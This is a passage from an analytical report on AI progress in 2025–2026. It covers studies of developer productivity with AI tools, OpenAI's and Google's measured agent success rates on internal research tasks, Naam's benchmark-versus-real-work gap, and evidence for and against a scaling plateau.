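METR therefore considers its figures a likely lower bound, and its *Progress Report* (2026) describes newer models as causing "material acceleration". That is probably right, but the trial can't show how large the speed-up is. Developers' reluctance to give up AI is some evidence that it helps them, though weaker than it would have been before the first trial showed that they had misjudged its effect. Many developers also now run several agents at once and do something else while they wait, which makes it hard to count the hours spent on any one task.

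### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for AI tools without limits.

The company reached the goal in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-authored. The median pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61, even though a target like this can encourage people to split their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days accounted for at most a fifth of the gain.

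AI may not have caused the whole doubling. He et al. compared developers with their coworkers in the same month and attributed an increase of about 46% to AI. Two other statistical methods gave much smaller and less certain estimates. They may understate the gain because they treat the steep rise in early 2026 as a general time trend, even though almost everyone was using more AI then.

Human reviewers could not keep up. Pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check.

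| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| A review by AI | 19% | 84% |

Despite this, the share of changes that developers later undid did not rise. This counts against a sudden collapse in quality, though it would not reveal code that works today but will be hard to maintain. Bug fixes per developer rose faster than new features, but He and colleagues could not tell whether the bugs were old or came from the new AI-written code.

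Human review has not declined everywhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined more than 2,000 open-source repositories (collections of project code) from AI developers and other organisations. Among pull requests without traceable AI use, the share reviewed by a human stayed at about 80%. The share was typically eight percentage points lower among pull requests with traceable AI use, but this gap disappeared when the analysis gave each contributor equal weight. A minority of heavy AI users may therefore account for most of the gap.

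The company is close to a best case. Its gains were also uneven. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller gain was not statistically significant. That fits METR's first trial, in which AI did not help developers working on mature projects.

### From lines of code to releases

A pull request is only one step towards a finished product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, through each stage of production. They compared developers who adopted an AI tool with similar developers from exactly one year earlier, because by 2025 many apparent non-users were probably using AI privately.

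The table gives the increase at each stage. "All tools" covers autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types, and two later kinds of agent, one that works alongside the developer and one that works alone. A commit is a saved set of related changes, and a release is a version published for users.

| Stage | All tools | Autocomplete alone | Autocomplete, predicted by the formula below |
|---|---|---|---|
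| Lines of code | +1,630% | +228% | (starting value) |
| Files changed | +290% | +51% | +54% |
| Commits | +180% | +36% | +30% |
| Pull requests | +150% | +11% | +19% |
| Projects worked on | +50% | +14% | +13% |
| Releases | +30% | +10% | +9% |

The first row means little because AI tends to write long-winded code. The drop from commits to releases is harder to dismiss. Some of the rise in commits may be due to timing, because people often take up new tools when they are busy. Developers who adopted Docker, a tool without AI, also made 23% more commits, but the rise after adopting agents was several times larger.

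Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to "weak links". This is the bottleneck argument from the essay in The Gradient, applied to a single product. Each stage needs both the output of the previous stage and some human effort, such as reviewing, testing or deciding what to publish. The *elasticity of substitution* between the two measures how easily one can replace the other, and is zero when a stage needs them in fixed proportions. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25.

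With that value, the output Y of a stage depends on the previous stage's output X and human effort H roughly as

Y = (0.75/X³ + 0.25/H³)^(−1/3)

where all three start at 1. Autocomplete raised lines of code by 228%, so X is 3.28. If human effort stays at 1, Y is 1.54, a gain of 54% in files changed. Putting 1.54 back in as the next X gives 1.30 for commits, and so on down the last column of the table. Even if X became infinite, Y could not exceed 1.59. A tool that wrote unlimited code at no cost would therefore raise the output of the next stage by less than 60%.

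The formula fits these figures well, but Demirer and colleagues chose its two parameters to match them and call the model highly stylised. It is more useful for explaining how gains can shrink than for forecasting.

More releases also did not lead to more use. New iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, and new extensions for the Chrome browser more than doubled between 2023 and mid-2026. Yet each month's new apps did not attract more ratings or downloads in total in their first three months. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%, so most of the additional apps found almost no audience.

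### A lasting limit or a delay?

The ceiling in the formula holds only while human effort at the later stages stays fixed. If AI also doubles what people can do at those stages, H and X both double, and so does the output. Whether the limit lasts depends on how many of the later stages AI can take over.

AI has already begun to take over some of the later stages of software development. When Demirer and colleagues applied the formula to agents that work alongside a developer, it predicted much smaller gains in files, commits and pull requests than they observed. This is probably because these agents, unlike autocomplete, also help with later stages. The agents increased releases by 20%, compared with 10% for autocomplete. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI took over much of the reviewing within a year.

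The two studies disagree about why the gains grew over time. He and colleagues found that output rose with a developer's accumulated use of AI, which suggests that people need months to learn the tools. Demirer and colleagues credit better models. Among the earliest users of Claude Code, the gain in commits levelled off and then jumped when Claude Opus 4.5 came out. That timing favours better models as the explanation, but He and colleagues could not separate the two causes in their data, and both probably contribute. If better models are the main cause, a capability plateau would soon slow the gains in real work, but if practice matters more, output could keep rising for a while after the plateau.

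The evidence on reviewing and testing points to a delay more than a lasting limit. The flat download figures are harder to interpret. They cover barely a year of widespread use of agents, and a good app can take longer than three months to attract users. They also exclude software that companies write for themselves, which may be useful with only a dozen users. But faster programming does not give people more time to use apps. Even very capable AI could fill the app stores without raising total use, which would disappoint investors who expected sales to grow as fast as the supply of code.

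## How AI agents perform on real research work at OpenAI and Google

AI companies are among the heaviest users of their own agents, and their records cover real work rather than tests. Recursive self-improvement would need agents that can do this work, with its vague instructions and half-finished code. In late 2026, OpenAI and Google published figures from their research teams. Naam, a futurist and science fiction author, used them to calculate a gap of more than 30-fold between benchmarks and real work.

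### How OpenAI measured success

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, analyses the tasks that the company's researchers gave to coding agents. Fortune (2026) called the picture it gives "unusually granular". The method had four steps:

1. Researchers gave agents whatever work they chose. The data cover most of this use, and "researcher" means anyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.
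2. OpenAI grouped the tasks by difficulty, using an estimate of how long each would take a person. METR, by contrast, timed people on many of its tasks.
3. An "agentic classifier", an AI agent that sorts records, judged whether each task had succeeded.
4. OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome, and any data point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

The last two steps probably overstate the agents' performance. An AI judge can accept a plausible result that a researcher later finds wrong, and tasks with a clear outcome are likely to be easier than the rest. OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary.

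People also often helped the agents, intervening at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the six months to July. OpenAI still announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The announcement fits the data only because "under human direction" allows frequent help.

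OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* (2026) report, on 18 November, gave success rates for agents working without help. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) lists the main estimates:

| Time a person would need | Success in March | Success in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

An agent that fails more often than it succeeds can still save time. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours and a failed attempt is worthless. If the agent succeeds 46% of the time, delegating the task saves 83 minutes on average, minus the time it takes to write the request and check the result. If it succeeds 23% of the time, the average saving before subtracting that time is only 41 minutes, which a slow check could easily use up.

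Researchers behave as if agents are worth having. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher used a little over $600 of computing a day on agents in mid-August and $2,400 a day in October. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. But the trade was hypothetical, and METR's first trial with programmers showed that people can badly misjudge how much time AI saves them.

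### Work that suits agents, and work that does not

Agents' success rates varied widely by task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models. This is probably because checking a run follows a routine, while inference code must be both correct and very fast on specialised chips.

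Agents have also become good at fixing OpenAI's internal research systems. Several teams there held office hours to help colleagues with their experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, presumably because people were getting their answers elsewhere, and one team stopped holding office hours. This evidence is informal, but unlike the success rates, it doesn't depend on a classifier.

High-level planning remained a minimal share of the agents' output at OpenAI between January and August, although output grew in all six phases of research that the company tracked, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. The researchers OpenAI interviewed for the November report criticised the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop", or careless, low-quality output. They said that the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra came from people, but that Codex had helped produce key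 insights about pretraining for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that their own edge in ideas would last. A few interviews cannot establish a trend, but these are consistent with METR's tests of judgment.

More code also did not lead to many more experiments. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026), a forum post about OpenAI's November charts, points out that lines of code per contributor rose roughly eightfold while experiments per researcher almost levelled off. OpenAI had warned in September that computing power and the tasks hardest to automate would become the bottlenecks. How often agents complete a task therefore doesn't show whether they speed up research as a whole.

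### Google's figures

Google is more cautious. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, and says that humans remain involved though some of the work is becoming automated. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. That percentage can't be compared directly with OpenAI's success rates, because an agent may have done most of the work on a change that a person steered.

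Using the model card (a summary of a model's design and test results) for Gemini 4 Argon, Naam calculates that the 80% horizon of Google's agents is about 9 minutes, compared with 12 minutes at OpenAI. The two companies use different models and tools, so the similar results make it less likely that the figures are low because of one company's odd way of counting. Both figures could still share a flaw, such as counting tasks that nobody could have completed.

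### How Naam gets a 33-fold gap

Naam starts with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. Models with a higher ECI tend to have longer METR time horizons, so Naam uses the index to estimate horizons for the models that OpenAI and Google used internally, which METR has not measured. He then divides each estimate by the horizon that the company's own records imply. He also makes the comparison with *AI 2027* and with the best model available on 1 September.

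| Benchmark-based horizon at 80% success | Multiple of OpenAI's internal horizon | Multiple of Google's internal horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Converted from the ECI of the same model | 33 | 41 |
| Original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
| Best model on 1 September, converted from ECI (26.7 hours) | 133 | 177 |

The internal horizons of 12 and 9 minutes come from dividing the last row's 26.7 hours by 133 and 177, respectively. If the first row is based on the same internal figures, the matched models have benchmark-based horizons of 6.6 and 6.2 hours.

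Naam blames the gap on benchmarks selecting for tidy tasks that a program can mark. He had already given a sceptic's view of recursive self-improvement in September, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), and he sees the internal records as the real-world evidence that earlier forecasters lacked.

METR's formula for the success curve, applied to OpenAI's published success rates, gives a rough check on Naam's 80% horizon of 12 minutes. If 2.8 and 5.7 hours represent the two ranges of task length, October's rates of 46% and 35% imply a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, which is close to Naam's figure.

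The 80% figure is very uncertain, however, because both success rates are far below 80%. If agents had succeeded at 38% of the longer tasks instead of 35%, the curve would be flatter and the 80% horizon would be under 7 minutes. At 32%, it would be 28 minutes. The same changes move the 50% horizon only between 2.0 and 2.3 hours. Comparing the 50% horizons is therefore much more reliable, and the gap there is smaller. The 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues measured is about 12 times the horizon in OpenAI's records.

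### Is the gap in level real?

In an addendum to his essay, Naam responds to three objections: ECI may not be the ideal measure, Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, and some of the tasks may be impossible.

An index like ECI can rank models well without showing how many hours of work each extra point is worth, so the conversion could be wrong by a large factor. But METR's direct measurements lead to a similar result. Its 27 hours at 50% success corresponds to a little over 5 hours at 80%. That is 27 times the 12 minutes from OpenAI's internal results, not far from Naam's ratio of 33. The much higher ratios in the last row of his table deserve less weight because they compare the companies' internal results with the best model from any developer, and 26.7 hours at 80% success would be about five times what METR's measurements suggest.

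Anthropic might be ahead, but it has not released comparable data. Naam says this is why he uses so little evidence from the company, and he calls its secrecy irresponsible. Anthropic has published a different measure, which can't be converted into a success rate for tasks of a given length. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August by this measure, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad request under human supervision, and the measure relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

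An outside test is more informative. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models with the highest ECI. Anthropic's best public model therefore also does worse on real work than one might expect from its index score. Even if Anthropic were far ahead, Naam's matched ratios would hold for OpenAI and Google, because each ratio compares a company's model with itself.

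The most serious objection is that some of the tasks may be impossible. METR designs its tasks to be solvable, but a researcher may ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist or to make an unworkable idea work. If one task in five is impossible, even a perfect agent succeeds only 80% of the time, and an imperfect one falls below 80% however short the tasks are. A low 80% horizon would then reflect the impossible tasks more than the agent's ability.

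### Slower growth, or a ceiling?

Naam also argues that the gap is widening. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or extrapolations from METR's data would predict. This claim matters more than the 33-fold ratio because, if real-world horizons grow more slowly than METR's, the delay gets longer every year instead of staying fixed. Automated research could then be much further away than the benchmarks suggest.

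OpenAI's success rates seem at first to support him. The same calculation gives an 80% horizon of 13 minutes for March. That horizon grew to 16 minutes over the next seven months, a doubling time of 19 months, compared with 3.6 months for METR's horizons. The 50% horizon grew much faster, from 51 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling every five months.

But a constant share of impossible tasks could produce much of this difference. As agents improve, they approach the ceiling this sets on their success rate, so their progress seems to slow down. The next table repeats the calculation after removing an assumed share of impossible tasks from both months and both length ranges.

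| Impossible tasks | 50% horizon, March to October | Doubling time | 80% horizon, March to October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51 minutes to 2.2 hours | 5.0 months | 13 to 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 10% | 1.0 to 3.0 hours | 4.4 months | 15 to 26 minutes | 9 months |
| 20% | 1.2 to 4.1 hours | 3.9 months | 19 to 44 minutes | 6 months |

If 20% of the tasks are impossible, the 50% horizon grows almost as fast as METR's, and most of the apparent slowness in the growth of the 80% horizon disappears. The gap in task length shrinks too, but agents still manage tasks only about a seventh as long as METR's tests would suggest. Naam's claim that the horizons are shorter is therefore much stronger than his claim that they grow more slowly. OpenAI could settle much of this by asking its own researchers to attempt a sample of the tasks that agents failed.

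The mix of tasks also changed between March and October, so better choices about what to delegate may explain part of the improvement. Suppose, as an extreme case, that agents succeed at 79% of training-run checks and 25% of inference coding tasks, and never improve at either. A researcher who delegates only inference coding sees 25% success. If checks later make up 39% of the delegated work, success rises to 46%.

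OpenAI's researchers delegated more monitoring of training runs, which agents do well, but they also delegated more high-level and longer tasks, which are harder. Agents' success rate rose on both shorter and longer tasks, and models improved on fixed benchmarks over the same months, so a change in the mix of tasks probably doesn't explain the whole rise. These results are evidence against a capability plateau.

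### If the rise continued

If success rates rose by the same number of percentage points over seven more months, they would reach 69% on the shorter tasks and 57% on the longer ones in May 2027. Another way to extend the trend is to use the odds of success (successes divided by failures), which grew by a factor of 2.9 for the shorter tasks and 3.6 for the longer ones. If the odds grew by the same factors again, the success rates in May would be 71% and 66%. By December 2027, both would be about 87%, and after that agents would do better on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones. That makes little sense, so at least one of the two odds trends has to change before then.

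OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If the 50% horizon kept doubling every five months, it would be about 23 hours by then, or three working days. The forecast at 80% success depends almost entirely on how many tasks are impossible. If none are, the horizon would be about half an hour. If 20% are, it would be about five hours on the remaining tasks. Both forecasts assume steady growth between March and October, but data from two dates isn't enough to tell whether success rose gradually or jumped with a single new model.

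## GPT-5 and the claim that scaling is reaching its limits

The release of GPT-5 in August 2025 persuaded many people that AI had reached a plateau. It came almost two and a half years after GPT-4 and looked like a small step. This view had some basis, because OpenAI's pretraining had hardly improved in that time. But other kinds of training had kept capabilities rising, and in 2026 pretraining began to improve again too.

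### What people expected from GPT-5

The name GPT-5 implied a large advance over GPT-4. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on that model, quotes OpenAI's explanation that each whole number in the series stood for a hundredfold increase in scale. GPT-4 had been far better than GPT-3, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, compared GPT-5 to a PhD-level expert in any subject.

GPT-5 combined a fast model with a slower reasoning model, and a router chose between them for each request. The router malfunctioned on launch day, which made GPT-5 seem weaker than it was. OpenAI also withdrew GPT-4o, which some users had become attached to, but restored it for paying customers within days. Marcus called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming", and Newport asked in The New Yorker what would happen if AI did not get much better.

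The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the combined benchmark score that Naam used, gives a steadier picture than the launch did. Epoch AI scales the index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

| Model | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
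| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 |

GPT-5 scored 24 points higher than GPT-4 but only 3 points higher than o3, which OpenAI had released less than four months earlier. Most of the improvement over GPT-4 had already appeared in OpenAI models with other names, such as o3.

Since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year. At that rate, it should have risen about 4 points between o3 and GPT-5. GPT-5 fell slightly short of that, but by less than the uncertainty in o3's score. Over the next ten months, the best score rose another 12.5 points, or about 15 a year. GPT-5 was slightly ahead of METR's original trend, in which time horizons double every seven months. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* calculates that o3, GPT-5 and two other models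 reached their time horizons one to three months earlier than that trend would predict.

Some people saw a plateau because they were looking at old benchmarks. *embrace the logs*, a personal blog post, points out that the best score on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, rose by about 20 points in 18 months and then by only 2 in the next 18, to GPT-5's 90%. Scores can't exceed 100%, so the curve would have flattened even if the models had kept improving at the same pace. Going from 88% to 90% removes a sixth of the remaining errors.

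### Two earlier walls

Marcus had published an essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, in March 2022. ChatGPT came out that November and GPT-4 the following March. The essay was a poor forecast of how much more useful the systems would become, though Marcus could fairly reply that his complaint was about reliability and that GPT-4 still invented facts.

The second alarm came in late 2024, when news reports said that OpenAI's next large model was improving less than the company had hoped. Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, also told a conference that pretraining as the field knew it would end because there is only one internet. OpenAI released the model as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It scored 137.6 on the ECI, about 9 points more than GPT-4o but 5 fewer than o1, which OpenAI had trained to reason with reinforcement learning and released two months earlier.

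So pretraining did stall at OpenAI, as the second alarm claimed, but AI progress overall did not. The two failed alarms show that a stall in one method is poor evidence of a general stall when developers have another method ready, though the next alarm could still be correct.

### What a scaling law predicts

Scaling laws predict a model's *loss*, which measures how poorly it predicts text it was not trained on. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate" as the next word. The loss for that word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability. It is 2.3 if the model gave "chocolate" a 10% chance, 0.69 if it gave 50%, and zero if it gave 100%. The model's loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average over all the tokens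 in a test text.

In a simple form, the law is

L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

where L is the loss, C is the computing power used in training and C₀ is a constant. Jared Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent of about 0.05 in 2020. Ten times as much computing power multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, which is a cut of about 11%.

| Computing power | Loss compared with the start |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
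| 10 times | 0.89 |
| 100 times | 0.79 |
| 1,000 times | 0.71 |
| About a million times | 0.50 |

Each further 11% cut in loss takes ten times as much computing power as the one before. The scaling law therefore predicts diminishing returns, so observing them does not show that scaling has hit a wall. The law would break if the loss stayed clearly above the predicted curve as computing power grew. More careful versions of the law also include a minimum loss, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Genewein and colleagues note that scaling laws have been highly predictive over a limited range, but that simple ones sometimes break down.

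### Why loss does not show which abilities will appear

A model could acquire an important skill without any visible change in the loss curve, because loss is an average over a huge number of tokens, most of which have nothing to do with any particular skill. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on a certain step in algebra, and a new model gives the right answer a 90% chance instead of 1%. The loss on those tokens falls by 4.5, but the average falls by only 0.00045.

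Scoring can also make steady improvement look sudden. A slightly lower error rate can sharply raise the share of long problems that a model solves, just as small errors can add up to an abrupt collapse on a long puzzle.

Reinforcement learning further weakens the link between loss and capability, because researchers measure loss at the end of pretraining, before reinforcement learning begins. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3. Their losses were about the same, but the capability scores were 127 and 149 (129 and 147 in Epoch AI's list). GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 also had similar losses, although GPT-5.5 scores 21 points higher on the ECI.

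### Data

Pretraining could run short of good text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested how much past progress in pretraining came from better data. They trained small models on different combinations of published training recipes and public datasets, using one of each per year from 2019 to 2025, and compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the computing power needed for a given score 12-fold, and better recipes reduced it 3.7-fold.

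In 2019 the standard public collection of training text had about 9 billion tokens, from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Later collections draw on the whole web and use trained filters to pick the most useful pages. Gains from larger collections and better filters can't continue forever. If text written by AI turns out to be a poor substitute, Patel and Han expect the main driver of pretraining progress to stall, though they have no particular reason to think this will happen.

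Their models were far smaller than the leading ones, and small models gain more from careful selection because they have less room for useless text. Large models may do better with more text of lower average quality. Developers can also train a model on the results of its own attempts at tasks, which Genewein and colleagues consider a plausible way around the shortage. This works best where a program can check the attempts, so a shortage of data would probably hurt most in fields where programs can't check them.

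### Computing power and its cost

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* calls growth in computing power the key to AI progress. Genewein and colleagues split the growth into three factors: each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing, companies spend about 2.5 times as much money, and better algorithms get about 3 times as much out of the same hardware. Together, these multiply "effective" computing power by about 11 each year.

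If spending stopped growing, the other two factors would still give 4.5-fold growth. With an exponent of 0.05, the loss would keep falling, but by about 7% a year instead of 11%.

Spending can't keep growing at its present rate for long. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending is growing fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Three more years of that growth would take its annual spending from $40 billion to about $2.6 trillion, more than most national economies produce in a year. Unless revenue grows on a scale no company has ever achieved, spending growth will have to slow before the end of the decade, and a collapse in funding could slow it sooner. This is the best reason to expect slower progress, but it suggests a slowdown around 2029, not in 2025 or 2026.

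### Energy and chips

The largest sites for one AI company now draw about a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. If the computing power of such a site grew fourfold a year and the work its chips did per watt grew 1.5-fold a year, its power demand would grow 2.7-fold a year and reach 19 gigawatts after three years. Companies can spread the load over several sites, but they still have to find the electricity, and local opposition is growing. In November 2026, US voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

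Epoch AI reports that demand for chips also continues to exceed supply, so companies have to divide the chips they have between training, research and paying customers. Such shortages delay growth more than they end it, because high prices encourage manufacturers and power companies to build more. But a new power station or chip factory takes years to build, while companies expect to quadruple their computing power every year.

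### The one-off gain from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning started with a very small share of companies' computing power, so they could expand it quickly without a matching rise in their total budget. Suppose total computing power grows fourfold a year and reinforcement learning goes from 1% of it to half within two years. Computing power for reinforcement learning would grow 800-fold (16 × 50) over those two years, but after that it could grow only as fast as the total.

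This was the reasoning behind the forecast in *METR Time Horizons* that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027. It predicted that the doubling time would return to seven months after two fast years that had made horizons about ten times longer than they would otherwise have been. *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* estimates a smaller one-time gain, worth less than a year of normal progress, and suggests that reinforcement learning had almost caught up with pretraining in xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025. If that is right, the slowdown should have been visible by 2026.

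The predicted slowdown was not visible in the ECI, where the best score rose by 7.4 points between December 2025 and June 2026, or about 15 a year. The evidence from time horizons is slightly less clear. METR first estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at almost five hours. Doubling every three and a half months would have raised the longest horizon to about 50 hours a year later, and doubling every seven months to about 16. Kinniment and colleagues measured horizons of up to 27 hours, which on its own suggests some slowing. But the five-hour and 27-hour figures come from different sets of tasks, so METR's own estimate of the recent trend, a doubling every 3.6 months, deserves more weight. The forecast looks wrong for 2026 but could still be right for 2027.

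The shape of the speed-up is also evidence against a purely one-off gain. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability. On three of them, reasoning models brought a sudden jump and then a trend two to three times as steep as before. A one-off gain would explain the jump but not the steeper trend that followed.

The fourth measure, based on unusual machine learning problems, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. The other three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, so progress in other areas may have sped up less.

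Companies also sped up at different times. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running pseudonymous forum thread, notes that the slope of OpenAI's ECI trend roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, and Anthropic's slope has stayed steep so far, though people dispute whether its speed-up came from reinforcement learning or from AI's help with research.

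### The AI100 panel and OpenAI's record

The most authoritative recent statement of the case for limits came on 10 November 2026 from a panel of 12 experts chaired by Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford. Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) convenes such a panel every five years to assess the field. Constantin (2026) reports in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* that the panel credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years, but thinks new, high-quality data is running short and computing power for the leading models costs too much. The panel expects the next advances to come from smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason.

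The panel expected progress to continue by other means rather than plateau. It also warned that its report would be out of date by the time anyone read it. Twelve days later, OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that companies should use loss to compare their models and set shared safety standards. The test text is OpenAI's own code, which it has kept out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures. The last column here converts each loss into the probability that a model typically gives to the correct next token.

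| Model or stage | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% |

The change from 40% to 47% looks small compared with the change in mathematics. Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Nobody has tested a rule that links losses below 0.70 to particular abilities, so OpenAI's expectations for that range deserve caution.

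In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Nine months at the later rate lower the loss by 0.12, more than four years at the earlier rate would. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speed-up of four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

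There are good reasons not to extend the steep line far into the future. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that loss hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and that the improvement began with GPT-5.3. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, attributes this to OpenAI failing to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixing the problems and applying two years of accumulated research at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from around March 2026 in much the same terms. On this view, loss is falling steeply because OpenAI is catching up, and the steep fall will end once it has used up the backlog of research.

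The way loss was measured may also explain part of the pattern. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord suspects this, and that OpenAI admits its test set is small. GPT-4o also uses larger tokens than GPT-4, and larger tokens are harder to predict. Suppose a text has 100 tokens and a model's total loss on it is 91, or 0.91 per token. If a new tokenizer cuts the same text into 90 tokens and the model predicts the text equally well, the loss per token rises to 1.01. If OpenAI did not correct for token size, the change could hide real progress before 2026 and exaggerate the contrast with what followed.

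Anthropic's data offer a partial check. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who helped discover the scaling laws, published the company's loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the acceleration is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. That continued fall fits gw's account of a problem particular to OpenAI.

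Neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a break like the one in OpenAI's loss. Three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, and that getting better at this can raise benchmark scores without changing the loss. If so, reinforcement learning may have contributed less just as pretraining began to contribute more, so the change did not show in the overall trend. Nobody has tested this, but it would also explain why the predicted slowdown did not appear.

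OpenAI's record is still strong evidence against part of the panel's view. If a shortage of data had already stopped pretraining, the loss could not have fallen this fast in 2026. The record can't show how much good text is left for 2027.

### Cheaper results

The panel's complaint about cost is fair for new frontier models, but the price of existing abilities is falling very fast. Emberson and Roodman of Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score in reasoning, mathematics and science has fallen about 13-fold a year on average. At that rate, a job that costs $1,000 today would cost $77 in a year and $6 in two.

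The rate at which prices fall varies widely around the average. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that range from about threefold a year on a mathematics competition to as much as 1,000-fold, depending on the level of performance. It also finds that the cost of running the leading models has risen even as prices for a given ability fell. Competition may explain some of the fall in prices, but it can't lower them forever.

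Falling prices matter most if capabilities plateau. Genewein and colleagues assume that prices fall fourfold a year, a slower rate that leaves out price competition. Even at that rate, work that needs $1 billion of computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years. A plateau would therefore not stop AI from spreading, because far more people could afford what only a few companies can pay for now.

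### What would count as a plateau now

One weak release is not enough to show that scaling is reaching its limits, as GPT-5 demonstrated. Neither is a flat curve on a benchmark with few solvable questions left, nor a flat loss. OpenAI's loss hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, yet the score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose by 27 points.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much progress does not depend on lower loss. Among open-weight reasoning models, the ECI at a fixed loss has risen about half as fast as the best ECI score (95% interval 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a complete halt in pretraining would cut the pace of progress by about half.

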